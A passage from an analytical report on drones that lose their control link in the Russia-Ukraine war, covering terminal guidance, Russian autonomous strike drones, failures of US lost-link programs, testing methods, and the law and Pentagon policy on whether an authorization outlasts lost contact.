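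A cable also works in places that radio can't reach. In an account from the Pulitzer Center, a Ukrainian pilot flew a fiber-optic drone into a pipe where two Russian soldiers were hiding. A radio-controlled drone could not have flown in, because it would have lost its signal that low. Fiber-optic drones can't be jammed, but they can lose their link if a dirty optical connector cuts off the video or the controls, so the unit's technician issues special pencils for cleaning the connectors.

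The cable keeps more human control than any other response to jamming in this war, which is a large advantage for preventing wrongful attacks. The pilot can see the target until impact and can still turn the drone away if a civilian appears.

### Finishing an attack when the signal drops

Terminal guidance accepts that the link may fail and gives the last part of the attack to the drone. In general terms, it works like this:

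1. The operator flies the drone close enough to find a target on the video.
2. The operator marks the target.
3. Software on the drone follows the marked object from one video image to the next and steers towards it, even if it moves.
4. If the link drops, the drone keeps following the object until it hits.

This is the default that continues an attack on a target already selected, so it is available only from the second step onwards. If the link fails while the operator is still searching, the drone has no target to follow and needs another default.

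Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems and a former drone operator, described this technology to Business Insider in August 2026. According to 24 Kanal (2026), a Ukrainian news outlet that summarised the interview, a considerable share of modern Ukrainian drones can lock on to a target. Zhluktenko's example was the Hornet, an attack drone from Perennial Autonomy. It communicates through Starlink satellites but can lose the signal during a sharp turn or steep dive. If it has locked on to its target, it can then complete the attack without further commands. Zhluktenko stressed that operators still choose the targets and that these drones are not fully autonomous weapons.

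The Hornet's link can fail during its dive without any enemy action. FPV drones have a similar problem when they descend behind trees or a ridge. If every drone broke off by default at the first loss of signal, an army would waste many attacks that nobody had jammed.

The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, traces both countries' work on this kind of image recognition to at least mid-2023. Russia was early to adopt it, in versions of its Lancet-3 loitering munition that appeared in the second half of that year. But in June 2025 the institute judged that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale.

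In September 2025 two Ukrainian companies, the drone maker Vyriy and the guidance specialist The Fourth Law, announced mass production of an FPV drone with terminal guidance. In October Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told Resilience Media that the aim was to put machine vision on "100%" of frontline drones. He said the immediate priority was to get a drone to its target without a connection. By late 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones, according to the news report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*.

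Accounts from the front fit this description. CEPA, another Washington think tank, watched a drone unit of Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attack a vehicle about 20 kilometres from the launch site. The link kept cutting in and out, but the drone stayed locked on and dived, and other drones confirmed the hit. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video, intercepted by Russians, of a Ukrainian drone locking on to its target and continuing after it loses its signal.

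Drones usually fly without a link to their operator for only a short time. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a defence-industry newsletter, reports that the Lupynis-10, an FPV drone that The Fourth Law sells with its TFL-1 guidance module, needs no link for the last 500 to 1,000 metres. At its top speed of 80 kilometres an hour, the drone would cover that distance in about 23 to 45 seconds. RBC-Ukraine (2025), citing Le Monde, puts the module's range at 400 to 500 metres, or about 20 seconds at the same speed.

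An authorization that lasts one minute and is renewed every ten seconds would still be valid at the end of nearly all these attacks. So for terminal guidance at this range, people who want drones to continue after losing contact and people who want their authority to expire would mostly program the same behavior. They would start to disagree over longer flights, such as those of drones that can lock on from two kilometres or search for targets themselves.

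Short range also limits what terminal guidance can do against jamming. The guidance defeats a small jammer on a tank because the operator can mark the tank before the drone reaches the interference. But if a stronger jammer cuts the link three kilometres from the target, and the operator can't mark the target until the drone is within one kilometre, the guidance never starts. The drone would need the much more advanced ability to fly the two kilometres in between and find the target itself.

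### Hit rates, prices and the people who report them

Most of the public figures concern TFL-1, and many come from people who sell it. Litnarovych, writing for the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, quotes Yaroslav Azhnyuk, chief executive of The Fourth Law. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) quotes Vyriy, which builds the module into its own aircraft. DroneXL (2026) and UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* are trade press articles. The table also includes the 2025 CSIS report on Ukraine's autonomous warfare and a figure from Auterion, an American company that also makes fire-and-forget guidance for drones.

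| Figure | Who reported it | Does the source sell the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeed 10–20% of the time without autonomous navigation and 70–80% with it | CSIS, in 2025 | No |
| About 80% of Lupynis-10 attacks hit | Ukraine's Arms Monitor | No, but the figure appears in a profile of the maker's products |
| TFL-1 makes strikes 2 to 4 times as effective | The Fourth Law, quoted by Litnarovych | Yes |
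| TFL-1 adds about 10% to a drone's cost | The Fourth Law, quoted by DroneXL | Yes |
| All of the first 10 test launches hit | RBC-Ukraine and UAS Vision | No, though neither says who recorded the results |
| A module costs about $100, and roughly 20 brigades use it | UAS Vision | No |
| A Vyriy drone with the module costs 18,500 hryvnias, about $448 | Vyriy, quoted by Ukrainska Pravda | Yes |
| Ukraine is to receive 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract | Auterion, in July 2025 | Yes |

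The hit rates roughly agree. If ordinary drones hit 20% of the time and guided ones 80%, guidance multiplies hits by four, which is the top of the range The Fourth Law gives. But a fourfold improvement is only possible where ordinary drones hit no more than 25% of the time. On a quiet part of the front where 40% already hit, even a perfect module could only multiply hits by two and a half. The agreement may also be weak evidence if the think tank, the newsletter and the company all heard similar numbers from the same few units.

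Ten hits out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds. A drone that hit 75% of the time would hit all ten targets in about one in 18 ten-strike tests, and a unit testing new equipment will probably choose good pilots and clear targets.

Hit rates also depend on which flights the sources count. Suppose jamming or gunfire stops half the drones before their operators can mark a target, and 80% of the rest hit. A company could truthfully report an 80% hit rate for its guidance, but only 40% of the drones the army launched would have hit a target. None of the sources in the table makes clear which flights it counts.

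Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, commander of the 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade, said that the brigade's pilots had flown with the TFL-1 module since March 2025 and found it effective against jamming. Shevchuk doesn't sell drones, but his endorsement appears in Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, an article about the company's search for investors.

Terminal guidance could deliver a small fraction of the benefit The Fourth Law advertises and still give a commander more hits for the same money. If a module raises the price of a drone by 10%, it pays for itself once hits rise by 10%, for example from 30% of launches to 33%. The $100 price reported in the trade press suggests a larger price increase, because it is more than a fifth of what Vyriy charges for the whole drone, but a rise in hits from 30% to about 39% would still be enough.

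Some other equipment costs far more than guidance. RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* puts the night version of the Lupynis-10, which has a thermal camera, at 48,000 hryvnias, more than twice the 20,500 that Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives for the ordinary version. Price is therefore unlikely to slow the spread of guidance.

It is harder to judge how many drones have terminal guidance, and the figures here don't give a reliable share of those now flying. Auterion's 33,000 kits would be one of the largest known orders, but if Ukraine uses at least 200,000 drones a month, they would equip about five days' supply at most. The Fourth Law says it designed TFL-1 for production of hundreds of thousands a month, but that describes potential output, not deliveries. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Ukraine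 approved another drone with the module for large-scale purchase.

The National Guard's switch to fiber-optic cable for most of its drones is another reason not to overrate terminal guidance. Cables can snag, so the force would probably not have switched if a cheap module solved the jamming problem. The most likely explanation is that pilots need video all the way to the target to find it in the first place, which terminal guidance doesn't provide and a cable does.

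### Drones that choose the target

In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who had worked in Ukraine's defence ministry, said full autonomy was still far from deployment at the front. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, she described separate functions, such as navigation and target recognition, that did not together make a fully autonomous system. Since then the evidence that Russia uses fully autonomous systems has grown, but there is still much less of it than there is for terminal guidance.

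Russia's basic Shahed-type drone flies without an operator but does not choose its target. It flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so it has no control link to lose, and Ukraine can only try to shoot it down or disrupt its satellite navigation. CSIS counts about 5,300 of these drones in October 2025. They work much like slow cruise missiles, so they are suited to attacking a power station but not a moving lorry. Ukrainian investigators have since found some Shahed-type drones with cameras and radio modems that let an operator steer them. These can attack moving targets, but Ukraine can jam their radio link.

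The V2U, by contrast, reportedly searches for its own targets. Bondar's 2026 paper for CSIS calls it the closest anyone has come to real autonomy, but says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with complete autonomy, meaning one that takes a goal and works out everything else, including its route and how to strike. Later the paper says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The statements are consistent only if the second uses a looser definition, closer to the Pentagon's, in which selecting and engaging a target is enough.

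During 2026 similar technology appeared on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia produces in large numbers. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, wrote on Facebook that a Molniya without a control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site. According to InternetUA, which relayed the post, the drone carried only a camera and a computer. Beskrestnov had seen the same arrangement on the V2U and called its spread to the Molniya a bad sign. *Russia adopts low-cost navigation workaround for Molniya attack drones* (Chang, 2026) describes Molniyas that hold their course without satellite navigation, using a camera to read a civilian compass.

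A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but it doesn't show that the drone chose a target. A drone that compares its camera view with stored pictures could fly to a fixed point without an antenna and crash there.

The better evidence comes from an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia five days later. A Molniya exploded near a petrol station on 6 July and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, sets out why Ukrainian experts think that these drones were autonomous:

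- They had no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal drone was not transmitting.
- Their computers held images of the terrain for navigation.
- The code on the computers listed the kinds of object that the drones should recognize and attack.

Only the last of these bears directly on target selection. The investigators could read it because the Russians had not encrypted the computer, an Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars and is sold for civilian robots. Finding such a module proves little by itself, since a missile could use it just for navigation. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile in August.

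Ukrainian officials supplied most of this evidence, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Reporters from The New York Times did see the wreckage of two drones of this type and photographed the modules inside. Meduza points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The drone reportedly had a narrower role than headlines calling it fully autonomous suggested. People programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, and as it approached, it was supposed to pick out an object there, such as a propane tank. That is closer to Operation Spiderweb, where Ukrainian drones chose among aircraft in groups that operators had selected, than to a weapon that searches a region for anything to attack. It might even count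 as semi-autonomous under the US definitions if the tanks at one station are a "specific target group".

The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the target, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. It doesn't seem to have mistaken people for a target, and a program that recognised propane tanks perfectly could also have hit the building. A pilot with working video might have steered round it, though piloted drones also hit buildings, and the people who chose to target a petrol station in a city had already put civilians in danger.

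This drone also had no link for the enemy to jam, but that meant nobody could recall it or renew its authority. Supporters of letting weapons continue after losing contact warn that strict rules might push manufacturers to leave out the link, but Russia appears to have left it out simply because of jamming.

The account of Ukraine's reported ten-drone attack near Bakhmut still comes only from the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who says operators checked the result by flying other drones into the area. Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, gave firmer information in a July 2026 interview. He said Ukraine had tested, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses its targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced it, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those strikes.

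These tests seem to conflict with Ukraine's rules. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, but that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons as a whole. The ministry may treat experiments as an exception, or the rule may be narrower than it sounds.

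By late 2026 there is plenty of evidence that both armies let drones finish attacks that an operator began. The evidence for drones that choose their own targets consists of recovered Russian hardware, one investigated attack that killed civilians, and statements from a few Ukrainians about their own side's tests. This shows that such weapons have reached combat, but it is far too little to judge how well they choose targets.

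### Mistakes that nobody sees

Nearly all the published results are successes. Companies release videos of hits to win orders, and army units also have a reason to report hits, because Ukraine gives its soldiers points to spend on equipment when a strike is confirmed. According to Ukrainska Pravda, a strike with a TFL-1 drone earns extra points, and one point is worth about 10,000 hryvnias of equipment. The scheme gives nobody a reason to document a strike on the wrong target.

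A lost link makes mistakes still harder to find because the video usually disappears with the control signal. If the drone's software switches from a military lorry to a civilian one in the last ten seconds, the operator's screen may already be blank. Another drone can check the result, as in the Khartiia Brigade's attack, but a crew will normally look where it expected a hit. A drone that followed the wrong vehicle round a corner could therefore be recorded as a miss.

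Most of the experience also comes from an area with very few civilians. Analysts describe the front as a "kill zone", wider than the 18-mile range of ordinary artillery, where either army can kill anyone moving on foot or in a vehicle. Most vehicles there are military, so a drone that picks the wrong one will often still hit a lawful target. The same software would make more serious mistakes on a city street.

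Ukraine has begun to use AI-assisted drones much further behind the front. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, from June 2026, describes attacks on lorries, fuel tankers, railway wagons and ships up to 150 miles behind the front, including on the highways to Crimea, which civilians also use. An operator who marks each vehicle can reduce the danger to civilians, but a low error rate in the kill zone would be weak evidence of a low rate on a highway.

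A useful study would follow a known number of drones after they lost contact and record everything they hit. To be reasonably confident that the rate of wrongful hits is below the 1.2% in the earlier break-even example, researchers would need to observe about 250 such attacks with no wrongful hits. For the 0.2% threshold near civilians, they would need about 1,500. Ukraine probably loses contact with that many drones in a few days, so the hard part is tracking where they go. Neither army has published such a count.

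## How lost-link programs have failed in practice

All three positions assume that a weapon that loses contact will follow its programming. Large American drones provide the best evidence, because the US military has flown them for decades and publishes summaries of many crash investigations. For a lost-link program to work, the aircraft has to detect the loss, choose a response that suits the situation and navigate well enough to carry it out. Somebody also has to tell air traffic controllers and neighbouring forces what the aircraft will do.

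The American drones described here couldn't choose targets for themselves, so their failures concern where they flew, not what they attacked.

### Aircraft that did not come home

On 13 September 2009, an American crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it flew on towards Tajikistan. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, whose missile knocked out the Reaper's engine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*. The controller then regained control at the last minute and deliberately steered the Reaper into a remote mountainside. The Daily Herald, reprinting a Washington Post investigation, reports only that fighters shot it down.

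The U.S. Air Force's statement at the time, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, mentions no injuries on the ground and says the crash will be investigated. Neither the statement nor the magazine explains why the aircraft didn't turn back. The software may have failed to detect the loss of contact, had no usable return route, or failed to follow the one it had.

On 2 August 2010, operators in Maryland lost contact with a Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopter about 75 minutes into a test flight. Its lost-link program should have returned it to base, but it flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) into the restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy attributed this to a "software anomaly", according to FlightGlobal, and restricted Fire Scout operations afterwards. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed. Its headline exaggerates, since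 a Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said the aircraft was about 40 miles from the city.

The operators recovered the Fire Scout by switching to another ground control station. This suggests that the aircraft's radio still worked and that at least part of the link problem was on the ground. The more serious failure was that the aircraft didn't follow its return program after losing the link.

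On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona launched an RQ-7B Shadow, an unarmed Army surveillance drone, and lost the link almost immediately. A hiker found the aircraft on 9 February in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, after it had flown about 630 miles. Its often-quoted range of 77 miles is the limit of its radio link, and its fuel can take it farther. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told Stars and Stripes that the emergency program might have failed and that the aircraft probably "just kept flying" in the direction it was last pointed.

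The radar track only partly fits that explanation. The Shadow flew east into New Mexico, then turned sharply north, so something changed its course after the launch. The Army hadn't released its findings when the article appeared. The return program is still the part most likely to have failed, but nobody outside the investigation could say why.

An aircraft that loses contact sometimes keeps flying until something else brings it down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* describes a high-altitude surveillance drone that lost all its links over Afghanistan on 20 August 2011. The controller followed the correct procedures but couldn't regain contact. Radar showed the drone flying on until ordinary turbulence threw it out of control at 51,000 feet.

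### Programs that worked as written

A lost-link program can also run exactly as written and still destroy the aircraft. On 24 September 2020, a Reaper had just landed at an air base in Kuwait when it lost its satellite link. Another crew had tried to launch a second Reaper on the same radio frequency, according to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command responsible for these aircraft. The first Reaper was already turning out of control when its lost-link program increased engine power to take off again, and it ran off the runway.

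The software correctly detected the lost link. Its response might have suited an aircraft in flight but was wrong for one slowing down on a runway. An armed system could have the same problem if its designers wrote one rule for the whole mission, because permission to continue might be reasonable in the last seconds of an attack but dangerous just after launch.

Crews can also load the wrong instructions. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021), an article from the US Army's safety centre, describes an accident in which soldiers didn't load the lost-link settings correctly or point one of the aircraft's antennas at the ground terminal. The aircraft ran out of fuel and ditched. Better software for choosing a response wouldn't have helped much if it relied on the same bad settings.

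Designers may also assume that the link will fail while everything else keeps working. In June 2015, leaking fuel caught fire on an MQ-1B Predator, an older armed drone. U.S. Air Force investigators concluded that the fire damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls, so the Predator couldn't fly its lost-link route. Enemy gunfire could do the same damage, so peacetime radio dropouts are a poor guide to how a lost-link default will perform in combat.

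Ground crews can also fail to detect that they have regained control of an aircraft. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED* describes a Predator whose crew stopped receiving its data on 8 March 2016. They regained control while working through a checklist, but nothing at the ground station showed it. They didn't move their controls to the positions needed to keep the Predator flying, and it descended into the ground. Investigators also blamed unclear emergency guidance.

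That crew could have prevented the crash by moving the controls, if they had known that their commands were getting through. With the same kind of fault in an armed system, operators could send a command that they believe the weapon can't receive. A ground station therefore needs to show separately whether each direction of the link is working.

### Strike drones that crossed the wrong border

The drones that strayed into NATO countries in 2026 probably did so for a reason other than a lost link. Many long-range strike drones, like the basic Shahed, have no link to an operator. If electronic warfare disrupts their satellite navigation, they may keep flying towards the wrong place because their software has miscalculated where the target is.

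Daily Baltic reports that Ukraine denied deliberately routing drones through Estonia, and that the recovered parts didn't contradict the denial. The parts didn't establish a cause either. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, thought a crew might have entered the wrong route. In that case, the drone would have navigated correctly, and the mistake would have happened before launch.

Such a flight can be hard to predict. On 1 September, Estonia detected about a dozen drones near its border during a Ukrainian attack on western Russia. One flew towards the city of Narva, so Estonia warned the public and NATO scrambled Turkish fighters. According to *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026), that drone turned back before the border, but another entered Estonia about half an hour later. Hours afterwards, a resident found a damaged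 drone in Romania's Vaslui County. The damage alone doesn't show whether jamming, gunfire or a bad route brought it there.

The drones that strayed on 11 November prompted brief warnings to take shelter in all three Baltic states. One of them crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia, and Herem had no confirmed explanation for its route. Sytas and Golubkova note that Ukrainian drones had also entered Finland's airspace during the year.

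Governments can't count on being able to stop a drone that has lost contact. An F-15E hit a Reaper in 2009, but NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania on 11 November and failed, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. Estonians found drone wreckage near the village of Aakre on 24 August, and the authorities still don't know when the drone arrived.

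Telling others what an aircraft will do is difficult even in peacetime. During the Fire Scout flight, US aviation authorities knew that the helicopter belonged to the Navy, but they could not predict where it would go from its published default. AVweb's *Fallout From The Runaway DC UAV* reports that Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who commanded the defence of North American airspace, was watching "very closely". After the Shadow disappeared, the Army announced that it had probably broken up near the launch site, although radar had recorded more than five hours of its flight.

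### How often programs fail

Accident reports can show how a lost-link program fails, but not how often. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would also need to know how many aircraft lost contact and then came home or reconnected without trouble. Scharre says that losing a link is not unusual and that designers plan for it, so there are probably many such cases, but they rarely lead to a published investigation.

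The available totals mix many causes, and none of the figures here is a failure rate for lost-link programs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014), another reprint of the Washington Post investigation, counts more than 400 large US military drones that crashed in major accidents after 2001, through mechanical breakdown, human error, bad weather and other causes. Drone Wars UK describes its *Drone crash database*, which covers large military drones from 2007, as almost certainly incomplete. According to Koch, human error caused 40% of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, up from 17% in the previous three years.

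Koch reports that the Army's Shadows flew 77,286 hours in fiscal 2017, the year of the flight to Colorado, but the failure rate depends heavily on the missing count of lost links. If the Shadows lost contact once every 100 hours, they had about 770 lost links, and one runaway would be a failure rate of about 0.13%. If they lost contact once every 1,000 hours, the rate would be about 1.3%. Both intervals are hypothetical, and any other failures that year would raise the rate.

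Investigators can't always tell whether a lost-link program worked. A Predator lost contact on 4 September 2017, and U.S. Air Force investigators never found the wreckage. They concluded that it crashed because the link was lost and not restored, for unknown reasons.

Figures from Estonia give a rough idea of how often drones stray. Herem said that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against nearby targets in Russia, while 39 had entered Estonian airspace. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about 2% are known to have entered Estonia. The share that went off course could be much higher, because radars miss some low-flying drones and others may have strayed into Russia or crashed.

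### Testing the program before the enemy does

Accident reports don't show how many times links were lost in total, but testers know how many times they cut the link, so they can estimate a failure rate. If 300 realistic tests all end well, they can be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1% in those conditions. They also need to recreate the situations that caused past accidents.

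| What went wrong | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The return program didn't work (Fire Scout) | Cut the link at many points in the flight, including just after different operator commands |
| The response didn't suit the phase of flight (Reaper in Kuwait) | Cut the link during taxiing, take-off and landing as well as in flight |
| The crew didn't notice that control had returned (Predator, 2016) | Restore only the link that carries commands and see whether the crew notices |
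| One fault disabled both the link and the response (Predator, 2015) | In a simulator, make the power supply or flight controls fail together with the link |
| The crew loaded the wrong settings (Koch's Army case) | Load missing or outdated settings and see whether the system refuses to launch |
| The aircraft may have lost its position (strayed strike drones) | Disrupt satellite navigation, first with the link working and then without it |

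The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, directs testers to use simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely. Test plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits. Testers must also evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions and recognise unexpected ones, and whether their instructions are good enough. These last two checks would have been relevant to the Predator crew in 2016.

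The manual's procedures are general and don't set out a lost-link test. They mention electronic attack only as an example, so Oktenli's claim that the manual directs lost-link testing goes somewhat beyond the text. It is also unclear whether the manual applies to a simple drone whose only independent behavior is a preset return.

Faults that appear only when certain conditions combine are easy to miss. For a drone with eight phases of flight, four link conditions, three navigation conditions and three versions of its settings, testing every combination would take 288 runs. The manual recommends up-to-date methods such as combinatorial testing. A common form of it covers every pair of conditions at least once, which would take only 32 runs here. Those runs would include a lost link during landing, the pair that caused the wrong response in Kuwait, but could miss a fault that appears only when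 three conditions combine.

Tests of an armed system need to track more than its flight path. In the Modern War Institute article on recovery, Oktenli proposes also recording the permission state. The table shows what testers could learn from this, using an invented test of a munition with a one-minute authorization. The munition is designed so that once permission has expired, only a person can issue a new one.

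| Seconds after the last renewal | What the testers do | Permission the design allows | Permission the recorder shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | Jam the link | Attack | Attack |
| 60–90 | Keep jamming | Track only | Track only |
| 90–92 | Pause, so an automatic renewal gets through | Track only | Attack |
| 92–150 | Jam again | Track only | Attack |

Observers on the ground will see nothing wrong if the munition circles quietly throughout, but the recording shows that a late renewal restored an expired permission for a full minute. Testers could repeat the run with short bursts of jamming to check whether the permission switches repeatedly between valid and expired.

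The recorder has to read the component that allows or blocks an attack. If it reads only the AI model's report, the log may show "track only" while the munition can still attack. The recorder also has to store the data on board, since a jammed munition can't transmit them. Testers therefore need to fly munitions without warheads and recover them.

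## Whether an authorization outlasts the loss of contact: law and policy

Suppose a commander approves a drone attack, the drone loses contact, and 20 minutes later it destroys a vehicle. No treaty in force settles whether the commander's approval still covers that strike. Treaties do settle the question for some mines, which also keep attacking after their users have lost control of them. For drones, lawyers have to rely on the general duties of people who plan and order attacks, and defence ministries add their own policies.

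### Mines that must stop working

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Many drifted away. At the 1907 peace conference in The Hague, the Chinese delegation said that loose mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians in fishing and trading boats. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which has three rules for weapons that have left their users' control:

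- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

Drifting mines in 1907 had no radio, so a crew usually lost control of a mine soon after putting it in the water. The first rule's one-hour limit let a fleeing warship drop mines in front of a pursuer while keeping ships that came by later safe. In effect, the rule authorizes a mine for up to an hour after the loss of control, and nobody can renew that authorization.

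The torpedo rule may be the better model for a loitering munition. Under that model, if an operator selects a tank, the link fails, and the tank has gone when the munition arrives, the munition should disarm and not look for another.

An hour would be far too long for a drone, which can fly much farther in that time than a mine drifts. The convention also applies only if every state in the war is a party, and Russia never signed it. But the *San Remo Manual* (1994), a restatement of the law of naval war by a group of experts, still repeats the one-hour limit for free-floating mines.

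The modern rules for land mines are in Amended Protocol II (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They are strictest for anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from a distance by artillery, rocket or aircraft. At least 90% of the activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

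If an army scatters 1,000 such mines, the protocol allows up to 100 to remain dangerous after a month and one after four months. If 100 do remain after a month, the back-up has to disable 99 of them. Designers of an expiring authorization could do the same by adding a second component that ends permission to attack if the clock fails. To be reasonably confident of a failure rate below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

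The protocol is looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no fixed deadline. The mine should stop working when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was placed. A mine can't detect when that happens, so someone has to guess in advance, just as a commander has to guess how long an order given to a drone will remain appropriate.

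The protocol also requires an army that lays anti-personnel mines without these mechanisms to fence the minefield and have soldiers monitor it, unless enemy action causes a loss of control that makes this impossible. It makes no such exception for scattered mines that fail to destroy themselves, because their timers work whether or not any soldiers are left. The same reasoning favours a time limit for drones.

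Neither treaty covers a drone in flight. Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition placed on, under or near the ground or another surface and designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A drone that lands beside a road and waits for its sensors to detect a lorry might meet that definition, but it probably wouldn't while circling above the road, although the danger to a civilian driver is much the same.

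### Duties when nobody can recall the weapon

Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions sets out three duties that apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. States that never joined the protocol, such as the United States, accept the core of these duties as binding.

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
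- **Precaution:** they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose means that reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

The law judges commanders by what they knew, or should have known, when they decided. Suppose a commander has good reason to attack a column of tanks, and refugees reach the column after the link fails. Their deaths don't by themselves make the decision to launch unlawful. The commander also doesn't breach the duty to cancel an attack, because the law doesn't require the impossible and the commander can't cancel without the link. This is the best legal argument that an authorization outlasts the loss of contact, and the law already treats artillery shells this way.

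The argument holds only if the commander allowed for the loss of contact. On a front with heavy jamming, that loss is easy to foresee, so a commander can't justify a launch by the ability to call it off later. The commander has to make the judgement about civilians earlier and more cautiously.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that civilians will reach the target during the flight, and an operator with a working link would notice and stop the attack nine times out of ten. If the link always worked, the chance of hitting civilians would be 1%. If jamming cuts the link on 60% of flights and the weapon continues, the chance is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10%, or 6.4%. A commander who ignored the jamming and used the 1% figure would therefore understate the risk more than sixfold. If the weapon instead stops when it loses contact, the chance is 0.4%.

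A 6.4% risk isn't automatically unlawful. It might be acceptable against a rocket launcher that is shelling a city and excessive against a parked lorry. The duty of precaution also applies to the commander's choice of means of attack, which includes what the weapon does by default when it loses contact. If a weapon that stops would achieve nearly as much, that duty is a reason to choose it. But an army may take military needs into account in deciding what is feasible, and it can argue that a weapon that stops would achieve very little against an enemy with jammers.

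The law is also unclear about how much one approval can cover. If an operator picks a tank and the weapon hits it, there is one attack and one judgement. But when a weapon searches for an hour without a link and hits three vehicles, lawyers disagree about whether the launch was a single attack or each strike needed its own assessment. Additional Protocol I partly answers this by forbidding a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. A commander who approves "any armoured vehicle in this town" for a weapon that will then be out of contact comes close to doing that.

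The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* places these duties on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon itself. It adds that feasible precautions may include monitoring the weapon or building in a mechanism that deactivates it automatically after a certain time, though it doesn't require a time limit for every weapon.

### The American directive, 2012 and 2023

For ten years the Department of Defense had an explicit rule for lost contact. Under its 2012 directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost contact, it was not to select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

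The sentence appears in a list of weapons that could go through the ordinary approval process. For weapons outside that list, three senior officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had to give approval before formal development and again before fielding. The directive therefore didn't rule out a drone that chose new targets when cut off, but such a drone would have needed this special approval.

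The 2023 directive omits the sentence without explanation. It has 24 pages instead of 15, with a flowchart and a new working group to guide officials through the reviews, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change and called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons.

Other parts of the 2023 text make it doubtful that the omission permits cut-off drones to find their own targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode of operation in which its makers intend it to function as an autonomous weapon. A lost-link program that selects new targets seems to be such a mode, so the drone would need senior approval. The older wording was still more useful to engineers because it specified what to build and test. Now they have to work out that a lost-link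 default can turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

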